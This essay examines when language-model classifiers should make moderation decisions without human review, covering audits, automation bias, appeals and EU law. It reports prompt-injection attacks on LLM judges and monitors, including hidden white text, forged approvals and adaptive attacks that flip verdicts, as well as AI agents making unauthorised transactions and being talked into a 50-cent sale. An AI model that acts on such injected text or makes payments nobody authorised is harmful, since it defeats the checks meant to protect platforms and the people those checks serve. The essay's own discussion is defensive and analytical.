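Limits on an AI agent should be set in code outside the model. In an OpenAI experiment, GPT-Red got Vendy, an AI agent running a vending machine, to offer an item worth over $100 for 50 cents, TechRepublic reports. A minimum price set this way would have prevented the sale. TechRepublic recommends human approval for payments, changes to access and destructive operations.

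OpenAI also tests a written policy that tells its agents when to ask the user for confirmation. In deliberately difficult workplace tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The reduction is worthwhile, but the policy works only when the model follows it, whereas code that blocks payments until a person approves them doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

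The main drawback of having a person confirm every deletion is delay. A scam stays up longer unless the code hides it in the meantime. Hiding posts can also do harm. If a campaign's posts are hidden on the weekend of a protest, restoring them later doesn't make up for the lost time.

### Delayed and graded penalties

A delay between the verdict and the penalty gives the user time to object and the platform time to notice a fault. With graduated penalties, such as strikes, a user rarely loses an account over one error. Suppose a forum wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and bans an account after five flags. A member who writes 100 harmless posts has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more, and so of a ban, is about 0.3%.

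This protection mostly disappears for people whose posts the model regularly misclassifies. If the false-alarm rate were 5% for someone who often uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, the chance of five or more flags in 100 posts would be 56%. A strike system therefore protects users much better against random errors than against systematic ones, so a forum should have a person check the earlier strikes before the last one takes effect.

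Delay can also harm people, such as the journalist in the Oversight Board's case, who needed Meta to act quickly on threats against her. A reasonable compromise is to hide the threatening post immediately but wait before imposing a permanent ban, because a hidden post is easier to restore than a lost business. OWASP similarly suggests matching the response to the certainty and likely impact of an attack, from logging it to slowing or suspending an account.

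### Random audits of confident verdicts

A confidence gate never sends confident errors to a person. To estimate how common they are, a platform can draw a random sample of the confident verdicts and have people judge the posts without seeing the classifier's labels. If they find 20 errors in 1,000 posts, the error rate is about 2%, with a margin of roughly 0.9 percentage points. At a minute per post, this takes around 17 hours.

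The platform should sample flagged and passed posts separately. In the earlier example with 10 million posts, 92% of the flags were wrong, and an audit of 100 flags would have shown this clearly. But only 1,000 of the nearly 9.9 million passed posts broke the rules, so a random audit of 1,000 passed posts would have about a 10% chance of finding any of them.

Rare attacks are hard to find for the same reason. If one approval in 1,000 is a hijack, a sample of 500 approvals has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance. Finding attacks that use hidden text would probably take less work if all approved submissions were searched for it.

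Platforms can use audits to decide whether to change a threshold, pause a type of automatic action or correct similar decisions. Audits don't help most of the people the classifier has wronged, because few of their cases are sampled. The samples need enough posts in each language and dialect to calculate a separate error rate for each.

OWASP recommends logging the input, the output, and the model and prompt versions for each decision. Without these records, an auditor who finds a wrongful ban may not be able to tell whether the policy, the model or the surrounding code caused it.

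### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two checks examine every post, and a harmful post gets through only if both miss it. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same posts, they miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, for two checks that each miss a share m,

share missed by both = m² + ρ · m(1 − m),

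where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With m = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, the checks together miss 5.5%, which is halfway between the best case and the worst.

An attacker can deliberately raise this correlation. Even if two models make fairly different mistakes on ordinary posts, the attacker can keep trying texts until one passes both. This happened in Nasr and colleagues' tests of combined detectors. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a second model chose the same wrong label for almost every hijack written with the monitor in mind. Testing both models on clean text would have greatly overstated the protection they gave.

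Adding checks also adds false alarms. If either of two checks can block a post and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, together they wrongly flag up to 10%. The order of the checks also matters, because a moderator who reviews only the posts that a classifier flagged can correct wrongful flags but will never see the harmful posts it passed.

Human moderators make good second checks mainly because their mistakes differ from the classifier's. A moderator looking at a normal page doesn't see white text on a white background, and has no reason to trust a claim of earlier approval in a data field. But some errors will still overlap. If the platform shows neither the model nor the moderator the comment that makes it obvious a reply is a joke, both may call the reply hateful.

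Human review takes a lot of time, and attackers can add to the workload. Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmless requests saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The three GLM judges then refused to pass 19–31% of the requests, up from 9–12%. Jev and the GPT judges showed no clear change. A spammer who floods a forum with such posts could roughly double the number in the review queue, leaving moderators less time for real threats. Limiting queries per account helps because the attack requires many posts.

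### Reviewers who see the verdict first

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, makes a reviewer's errors less independent of the model's. For example, a moderator might miss 10% of violations when working alone but 40% of those that a model has labelled "safe". If the model misses 10% of violations, the two together then miss 4%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

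In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with help from a simulated AI that favoured a particular race. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes swayed by them.

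Training people about AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor got six written cases with a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got only correct advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, they scored more than 20 percentage points lower on those cases.

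Neither experiment involved content moderators, who see far more cases and may learn where a model tends to go wrong. They also have less time for each case, which could make them rely on the model more. The size of the effect in moderation is therefore uncertain, but a platform can easily measure it by hiding the model's verdict from a random half of its reviewers.

The most obvious remedy for overreliance is to hide the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs like this, which make people think before accepting the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The extra effort is probably not worthwhile for every spam comment, but it's easy to justify for a permanent ban.

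The platform also has to give reviewers time and authority to disagree with the model. If it measures reviewers by how often they agree with the model, hiding the verdict from them won't help much. It must also check that the reviews happen at all, as Discord's skipped step showed.

### Notice and appeal

A removal notice that gives reasons lets the affected person supply information the classifier lacked. The man with his grandfather's pistol can point out that the barrel is plugged, but only if he knows that the forum removed his post for selling a working firearm, which he couldn't learn from a notice that reads "You broke our rules."

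The model's own rationale is a poor basis for this notice, because it may contain invented details or leave out what affected the verdict. The platform can instead identify the rule and the passage, and say whether a person reviewed the decision. It can also rerun the classifier with parts of the post removed and report which change would have reversed the verdict. This takes a few more model calls. But a scammer can use the same information to write a post that passes, so a platform may reasonably give less detail in cases of organised fraud.

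Having people review appeals, as the Oversight Board wants for borderline cases, takes less staff time than having them review every flag. If users appealed 5% of the 99,900 wrongful flags in the earlier example and each appeal took ten minutes to review, reviewers would need about 830 hours, compared with about 1,800 hours to check every flag for one minute.

Some people don't appeal because they never see the notice, don't know the language, or expect to lose. If users appealed 5% of wrongful flags and reviewers corrected 90% of those, appeals would fix only 4.5% of the total. A platform can correct more by searching for decisions similar to those overturned on appeal. If it finds that the model has been classifying a friendly phrase as a threat, it can restore all the affected posts, including those whose authors never appealed.

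When the classifier passes a harmful post, its author won't appeal, so the people the post targets should also be able to ask for a review. A person should handle that review too.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote content, stop payments or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement has to cover:

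- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision
- whether automated tools found the content or took part in the decision, where this applies
- the law or term that the user supposedly broke, and why
- how to challenge the decision

The article doesn't require a person to make the original decision, nor does it require the service to disclose the model's confidence. It applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details. It also excludes deceptive, high-volume commercial content and removals that authorities have ordered under the Act.

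Article 20 covers appeals on online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public. Users, and people whose report of a post the platform rejected, have at least six months to complain electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong. The part most relevant to classifiers, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars the platform from making them "solely on the basis of automated means".

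This rules out an appeal decided only by another model run, but "supervision" seems to require less than a person reading each complaint from the beginning. A platform might argue that an employee who approves a list of model recommendations is supervising them. The article also generally exempts micro and small enterprises. It covers users in the EU, so it should have applied to Camille Hanson, the teacher in Portugal whose appeal Meta rejected. It did not entitle her to a second internal review, but the platform has to tell people in her position about out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, which can't impose a binding decision.

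Other articles of the Act apply to the moderation system as a whole. The text adopted by the Council of the EU requires services to describe their algorithmic decision-making and human review in their terms, and to apply restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". Services must also offer a point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Their yearly moderation reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated systems, though most smaller firms are exempt. These indicators are closer than a count of removals to what the Oversight Board wanted from Meta.

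The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) applies to decisions based on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing an account that supports a business may well qualify, but losing a single comment probably doesn't. According to the legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the article is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

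There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must itself contain suitable safeguards. A platform might rely on the contract exception for bans, but it would have to show that deciding by machine alone was necessary.

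Having an employee sign off on a decision does not always avoid Article 22. In one case, the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated a loan applicant's score, and a bank employee refused the loan. The EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision because the bank relied on it so heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells a model's scores for job applicants, if employers nearly always follow them.

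A later case concerned how companies must explain automated decisions. According to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Agence Europe reports that the explanation must let the person understand how the company used their data and how different data would have changed the result, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. Rerunning a classifier without the disputed words would produce roughly this kind of explanation.

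The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. The list includes software that filters job applications, but not ordinary moderation of social media posts. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on most of the listed systems can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Recital 171 limits this right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias.

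These duties are not yet fully in force. An amendment postponed the main requirements for the listed systems to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before then. A rejected job applicant may be able to use it after that date, but a person who loses a social media account will still have to rely on the Digital Services Act and the GDPR.

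## Should a language-model classifier decide alone?

European law lets a platform remove a post without human involvement, but it bars the platform from settling the user's complaint by machine alone. The more general question is when a classifier's verdict should stand without anyone checking it. The argument against allowing this in consequential decisions, which have serious or hard-to-reverse effects on a person, has five premises:

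1. The person whose case it is, or an opponent, writes part of the input.
2. No available defence rules out prompt injection.
3. Some wrong verdicts carry high confidence, so nobody can rely on the classifier to flag its own errors.
4. In consequential decisions, such errors do serious or lasting harm.
5. External safeguards catch enough of these errors to justify their cost.

The argument's conclusion is that consequential decisions need external safeguards. Appeals and audits are external safeguards, so even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that a person must decide every case.

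### Text from people with an interest in the verdict

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it may not prove much. Courts, tax offices and human moderators also read text from people who want a particular outcome, and we still expect judges to hear defendants. But a court hears the other side and can demand documents, while a classifier usually sees only what the developer sends it. An attacker can also test text on a similar model before submitting it, which a defendant can't do with a judge.

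A developer can add facts that the submitter can't write, such as the age of an account or the name of whoever paid for an ad. After their phishing results, Li and colleagues advise developers not to let Jev treat fields that an attacker can write as trusted. This is good advice, but checking a claim against independent records is a safeguard outside the classifier, so it supports the conclusion that the classifier shouldn't decide alone.

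The objection to premise 2 is that systems resist attacks well on some rule-based tasks. In moderation, none of the forged approvals and verdicts got a harmful request past Jev. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, six systems had to choose between finishing the user's task and taking the attacker's action, and none ever chose the attacker's. A classifier might therefore be reliable enough to decide alone even if its defenses can't rule out every attack.

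These results come mainly from fixed attack texts. On other questions, an adaptive search overturned 92% of Jev's correct answers. The injected text in the two-way choice also raised Jev's probability for the attacker's action by 0.064, more than four times the largest rise in any LLM judge. Li and colleagues can't tell whether this means Jev is easier to sway. Before relying on high resistance, a developer would have to test it on the actual task, with attackers who adapt.

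Premises 1 and 2 matter less for wrongful bans than they seem to. People who inject text into their own posts usually want leniency, so the victims are the people those posts target. Most wrongful bans probably come from ordinary errors, which a perfect defence against injection would not prevent. The case for checking bans therefore rests mostly on the other three premises.

### Errors the classifier doesn't flag

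A defender of automation can reply to premise 3 that confidence can be useful without being perfect. In *Safety-Flag*, sending the least confident half of the verdicts to people lowered the error rate among the rest, by an amount that varied between models. The verdicts on all seven harmful requests that got past Jev with the teaching-slide sentence also had low confidence.

Agreement among several models is another possible signal. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a system for moderating hate speech in which three language models judge each post, and the verdict stands if all three agree. This saves a lot of human work, but the system has no way to correct a mistake that all three make.

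Among 143 unanimous verdicts analyzed in that study, the wrong ones were more likely to concern posts on which Korean annotators had disagreed. Some of the errors that remain after such a check are therefore hard cases, where a human reviewer might do no better. But other remaining errors are not hard cases, and reviewing half of all verdicts is a lot of work for a check that still misses them.

### How bad a wrong verdict is

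A platform might object to premise 4 on the grounds that losing an account is rarely a disaster, since the user can open another one and the platform can restore the old one. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes the harms in one news report as "potential risks rather than realized harms".

Public comments sent to the Oversight Board describe harm that bans had already done to people's finances, social lives and mental health. Some people could not download their own content. Others opened a new account and lost that too, because Meta forbids banned users from returning. Older systems may have banned many of them, but losing a business is just as harmful whichever system caused it.

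A better objection is that failing to ban someone can be as harmful as banning someone wrongly. The journalist whose face appeared under a bullseye needed the ban to come sooner, and a safeguard that only reversed bans would have made her situation worse. Premise 4 should therefore cover harmful posts that the classifier passes as well as harmless ones it flags.

### Are human reviewers more accurate?

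Premise 5 is the most doubtful, because people also make many mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that Facebook's moderators "make the wrong call in more than one out of every 10 cases". A centre at New York University applied that rate to the roughly three million posts moderators reviewed each day and estimated 300,000 daily mistakes, according to Business Insider India's *Facebook content moderators make 3 lakh blunders a day* (2020). That total is no more reliable than Zuckerberg's estimate, which is now eight years old.

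Measurements of disagreement suggest a similar error rate. *Venire* (2024), which proposes panels of moderators for difficult cases, cites the only two studies its researchers knew of that directly measured how often community moderators disagree. One found disagreement in 23% of 222 cases and the other in 13% of 134. If every case had one right answer and these figures describe pairs of moderators, the average moderator was wrong at least 11.5% of the time in the first study and 6.5% in the second. Some cases must have been contested, though, so part of the disagreement may not be error.

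On the social network Bluesky, language models judged rudeness about as consistently as people. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that human moderators agreed with each other on whether a post was rude 83% to 92% of the time, and that the models agreed with Bluesky's own moderation service 84% to 91% of the time. But the models flagged as rude 4% to 9% of the posts that all three human moderators thought broke no rule, though a fourth person would probably have flagged a few of them too.

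In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), professional reviewers did better than every model at judging whether content was suitable for advertisers to appear beside. A senior colleague graded a sample of the reviewers' work, which may have favoured the reviewers, and newer models may have closed the gap. Meta claims that its latest systems do better than human reviewers. The published figures therefore don't show that people make fewer mistakes than a good classifier.

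Premise 5 can still be true, because a reviewer only has to catch enough of the classifier's errors. Appeals suggest there are many to catch. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, according to a European Commission count reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

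This 30% is not an error rate. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy points out that not everyone whose post is wrongly removed will appeal, and that some groups appeal more readily than others. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Wrongful removals had probably increased, but nobody outside the company could calculate by how much.

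Davy wants platforms to publish their precision (the share of their removals that were right) and recall (the share of violations they detect). Independent experts asked Facebook for both figures in 2019, for human and automated decisions. The company used such measures internally but still hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers or its models make more mistakes.

### When a fallible reviewer is worth having

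The fact that people who appeal are a selected group helps premise 5, because reviewers find more errors among contested decisions than they would in a random sample. Write e for the share of verdicts that are wrong and r for the share of wrong verdicts that a reviewer corrects. H is the harm of leaving a wrong verdict in place, w the share of right verdicts that the reviewer mistakenly reverses, K the harm of each such reversal, and c the cost of a review. The average net benefit of one review is

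e · r · H − (1 − e) · w · K − c.

Suppose 2% of a forum's bans are wrong and each review costs €2. Suppose also that the reviewer corrects 80% of wrongful bans but mistakenly reverses 5% of justified ones, and that each mistaken reversal does €20 of harm. Reviewing every ban is then worthwhile if a wrongful ban does more than about €186 of harm. If the forum reviews only contested bans, and 30% of those are wrong, the threshold falls to about €11.

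In this example, the reviewer increases the total number of errors. Without review, 20 of 1,000 bans are wrong. Reviewing every ban leaves only four wrongful bans but lets back about 49 people who should have stayed banned. Review is still worthwhile if a wrongful ban takes away someone's livelihood and a returning spammer is only a nuisance. Comparing the total error rates of people and machines, as Meta does, therefore isn't enough to decide whether review is justified.

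If a mistaken reversal does as much harm as a wrongful ban, this reviewer does more harm than good, even if the reviews cost nothing. This may be true of credible threats of violence. A platform that wants people to review those bans needs much more careful reviewers, and should keep the account suspended until they finish.

### What review costs

Human review can delay the removal of real abuse, although hiding a post until the review avoids much of the delay. Relying on the software alone can also delay removal, because abuse that it misses may stay up until a person looks at it.

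Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reports that Facebook began telling some users in March 2020, when it was short of moderators, that nobody would review their reports. Three years later it still did so for reports that its automated tools rated as lower risk. An Axios reporter's ordinary reports about anti-transgender comments were unsuccessful, but Facebook removed all but three of the comments after the reporter contacted its press office.

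Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) also suggests that independent review catches abuse that platforms miss. The centre settles disputes between social media users and platforms. Among the cases it reviewed, it disagreed with the platform in 63% of those about content left up and 52% of those about content removed. These percentages don't apply to ordinary decisions, because people choose which disputes to bring, and they cover decisions by both people and software.

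Independent review is slow, however. The centre took 65 days on average to decide. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude that was blurred as the rules required, and Meta restored it in March 2026. That delay may be tolerable for one photograph but could ruin a small business that has lost its account.

Human review also exposes people to material that nobody should have to look at all day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls sparing moderators from this work the primary benefit of automation, but adds that the people who train the models face similar conditions. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that many of these trainers now seem likely to lose their jobs to the models they helped train.

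Under this argument, people need to review only consequential or contested decisions, not every violent post. Unfortunately, some of the most consequential bans involve child abuse material, so some exposure to disturbing material is unavoidable. Sometimes a reviewer can decide a case without opening the images, for example by finding that hackers controlled the account.

Staff costs vary greatly by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated a system in which a classifier ranks posts and people review the most suspicious ones. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce exposure to hate speech in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar effect. The researchers calculate that, in English and German, platforms could prevent most engagement with hate for less than the maximum fines under British and German law. Large companies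 could therefore probably afford the review, but the comparison doesn't establish that the benefit exceeds the cost, because a maximum fine isn't a measure of harm.

Finally, reviewers may merely confirm the classifier's decisions. If the forum's reviewer accepted nearly every ban, correcting only 10% of the wrongful ones and never reversing a justified one, a wrongful ban would have to do €1,000 of harm, rather than €186, to justify reviewing every ban. Review would still be worthwhile for accounts that people depend on for their livelihood, but not for hobby accounts.

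People do overrule software in some settings. *The Gray Area* (2026) studied disputed moderation cases on Reddit. In 93% of the sequences where a bot acted first and a person followed, the bot removed the content and the person then approved it. The figure covers only disputed cases, so it doesn't measure how many wrong removals moderators left alone. Still, volunteers who run their own community evidently don't defer to a bot just because it acted first. An outside contractor who has only seconds to review each post may behave differently.

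### The same error rate at different stakes

The premises are most convincing when a wrong verdict is both serious and hard to undo. Suppose one classifier is wrong in 2% of its adverse verdicts, whatever the company uses it for:

| Wrong verdict | Likely harm | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| An email goes to the spam folder | A late or missed message | The recipient, by opening the folder |
| A platform bans an account permanently | Lost contacts, work or income | Only the platform |
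| A forum hides a comment | One remark missing from a discussion | A moderator, after a complaint |
| A platform reports someone to the police | A search, an arrest or lasting suspicion | Nobody, completely |
| A funder puts an application on hold | Some delay | A member of staff |
| A funder finally rejects an application | A lost grant | Often nobody, once the money has gone elsewhere |

A spam filter can reasonably decide alone. The recipient can easily check the spam folder, and paying someone else to read every filtered email would be expensive and intrusive. The folder might contain something important, such as a job offer, but the recipient is well placed to know when to expect one. But a banned user can't restore their own account, so the platform has to provide a way to get it back.

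A classifier can probably hide comments on its own if users can complain and staff audit its decisions occasionally, since a moderator can restore a comment and the harm in the meantime is usually slight. But a person should check the evidence before the platform sends a report to the police. An appeal would come too late, because the platform can't undo a search of someone's home by withdrawing the report. If a post suggests that someone is in immediate danger, a wrong report and a late one can both be disastrous, so the platform should have staff on call at night to check it.

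A temporary hold can be a safeguard because it gives a specialist time to read a funding application. But a hold that lasts past the funding deadline has the same effect as a rejection, so a funder could let holds lapse after a week if nobody has reviewed them. On a social network, letting holds lapse would give attackers a reason to flood the review queue, and some of the LLM judges in Li and colleagues' tests would have allowed this. A hold on a suspected scam should therefore last until someone has reviewed it.

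These cases suggest that a classifier can decide alone when reversing its decision would repair most of the harm from a mistake. Otherwise, a person has to decide beforehand. Most moderation mistakes can be repaired this way, so requiring a person to decide every case would waste a lot of effort.

### What each side asks for

Meta accepts a version of the weaker claim. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), expert teams make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement" and inform law enforcement when the law requires it. The policy assigns roughly the right tasks to people, but users such as Camille Hanson, the teacher in Portugal, may never reach a person.

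EFF also accepts automation, but with more conditions. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, July 2026) makes eight recommendations on EFF's behalf, beginning with "Automated technologies should help, not replace, human moderators." This leaves open whether a person must decide every case, but EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of content moderation standards that permit automated removals and suspensions without human review if a company has "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". EFF does insist that human moderators decide appeals promptly and that users can provide context.

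The Oversight Board asks for human review of borderline appeals, a more modest request than EFF's, but it considers such review especially important when a single violation can end an account. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* also calls for continual testing of how automated systems perform for the users most at risk.

EFF's position on appeals seems better for permanent bans, because a classifier's confident errors don't look like borderline cases. The board's position is more practical for hidden comments, where there are far more appeals and much less at stake.

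Researchers mostly recommend dividing the work between models and people. *AI vs. Human Moderators* suggests using models as a first filter, with people checking afterwards, and *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) argues for a "human-first" approach after finding weaknesses in several moderation models. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL, objects that the shift to language models has happened largely without scrutiny or any known systematic assessment of its effect on human rights.

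Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told Axios that Facebook had acknowledged during the pandemic that AI was "still very imperfect" and that people had to stay involved. A 2025 joint declaration by free-expression experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies, which EFF quotes, warns that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship". Neither warning says that a person must decide every case.

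### A right to review that often fails

Even the weaker claim requires more than a complaint form. EU users can dispute a suspension through Appeals Centre Europe for free, and by March 2026 it had accepted more than 5,000 such disputes as eligible. It had been able to review the relevant content and decide in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned 35% of those suspensions, but the sample is too small and selective to infer much from it about the rest.

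In most of the other disputes, the platforms could not or would not provide the post that had supposedly broken the rules. Some said they couldn't find it, and some sent only the text of the user's profile. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default, but such a decision is purely procedural.

A reviewer who can't find the post that led to a permanent ban has no good basis for upholding the ban. The decision logs that OWASP recommends would solve part of this problem if platforms sent them to the reviewer when a user complains.
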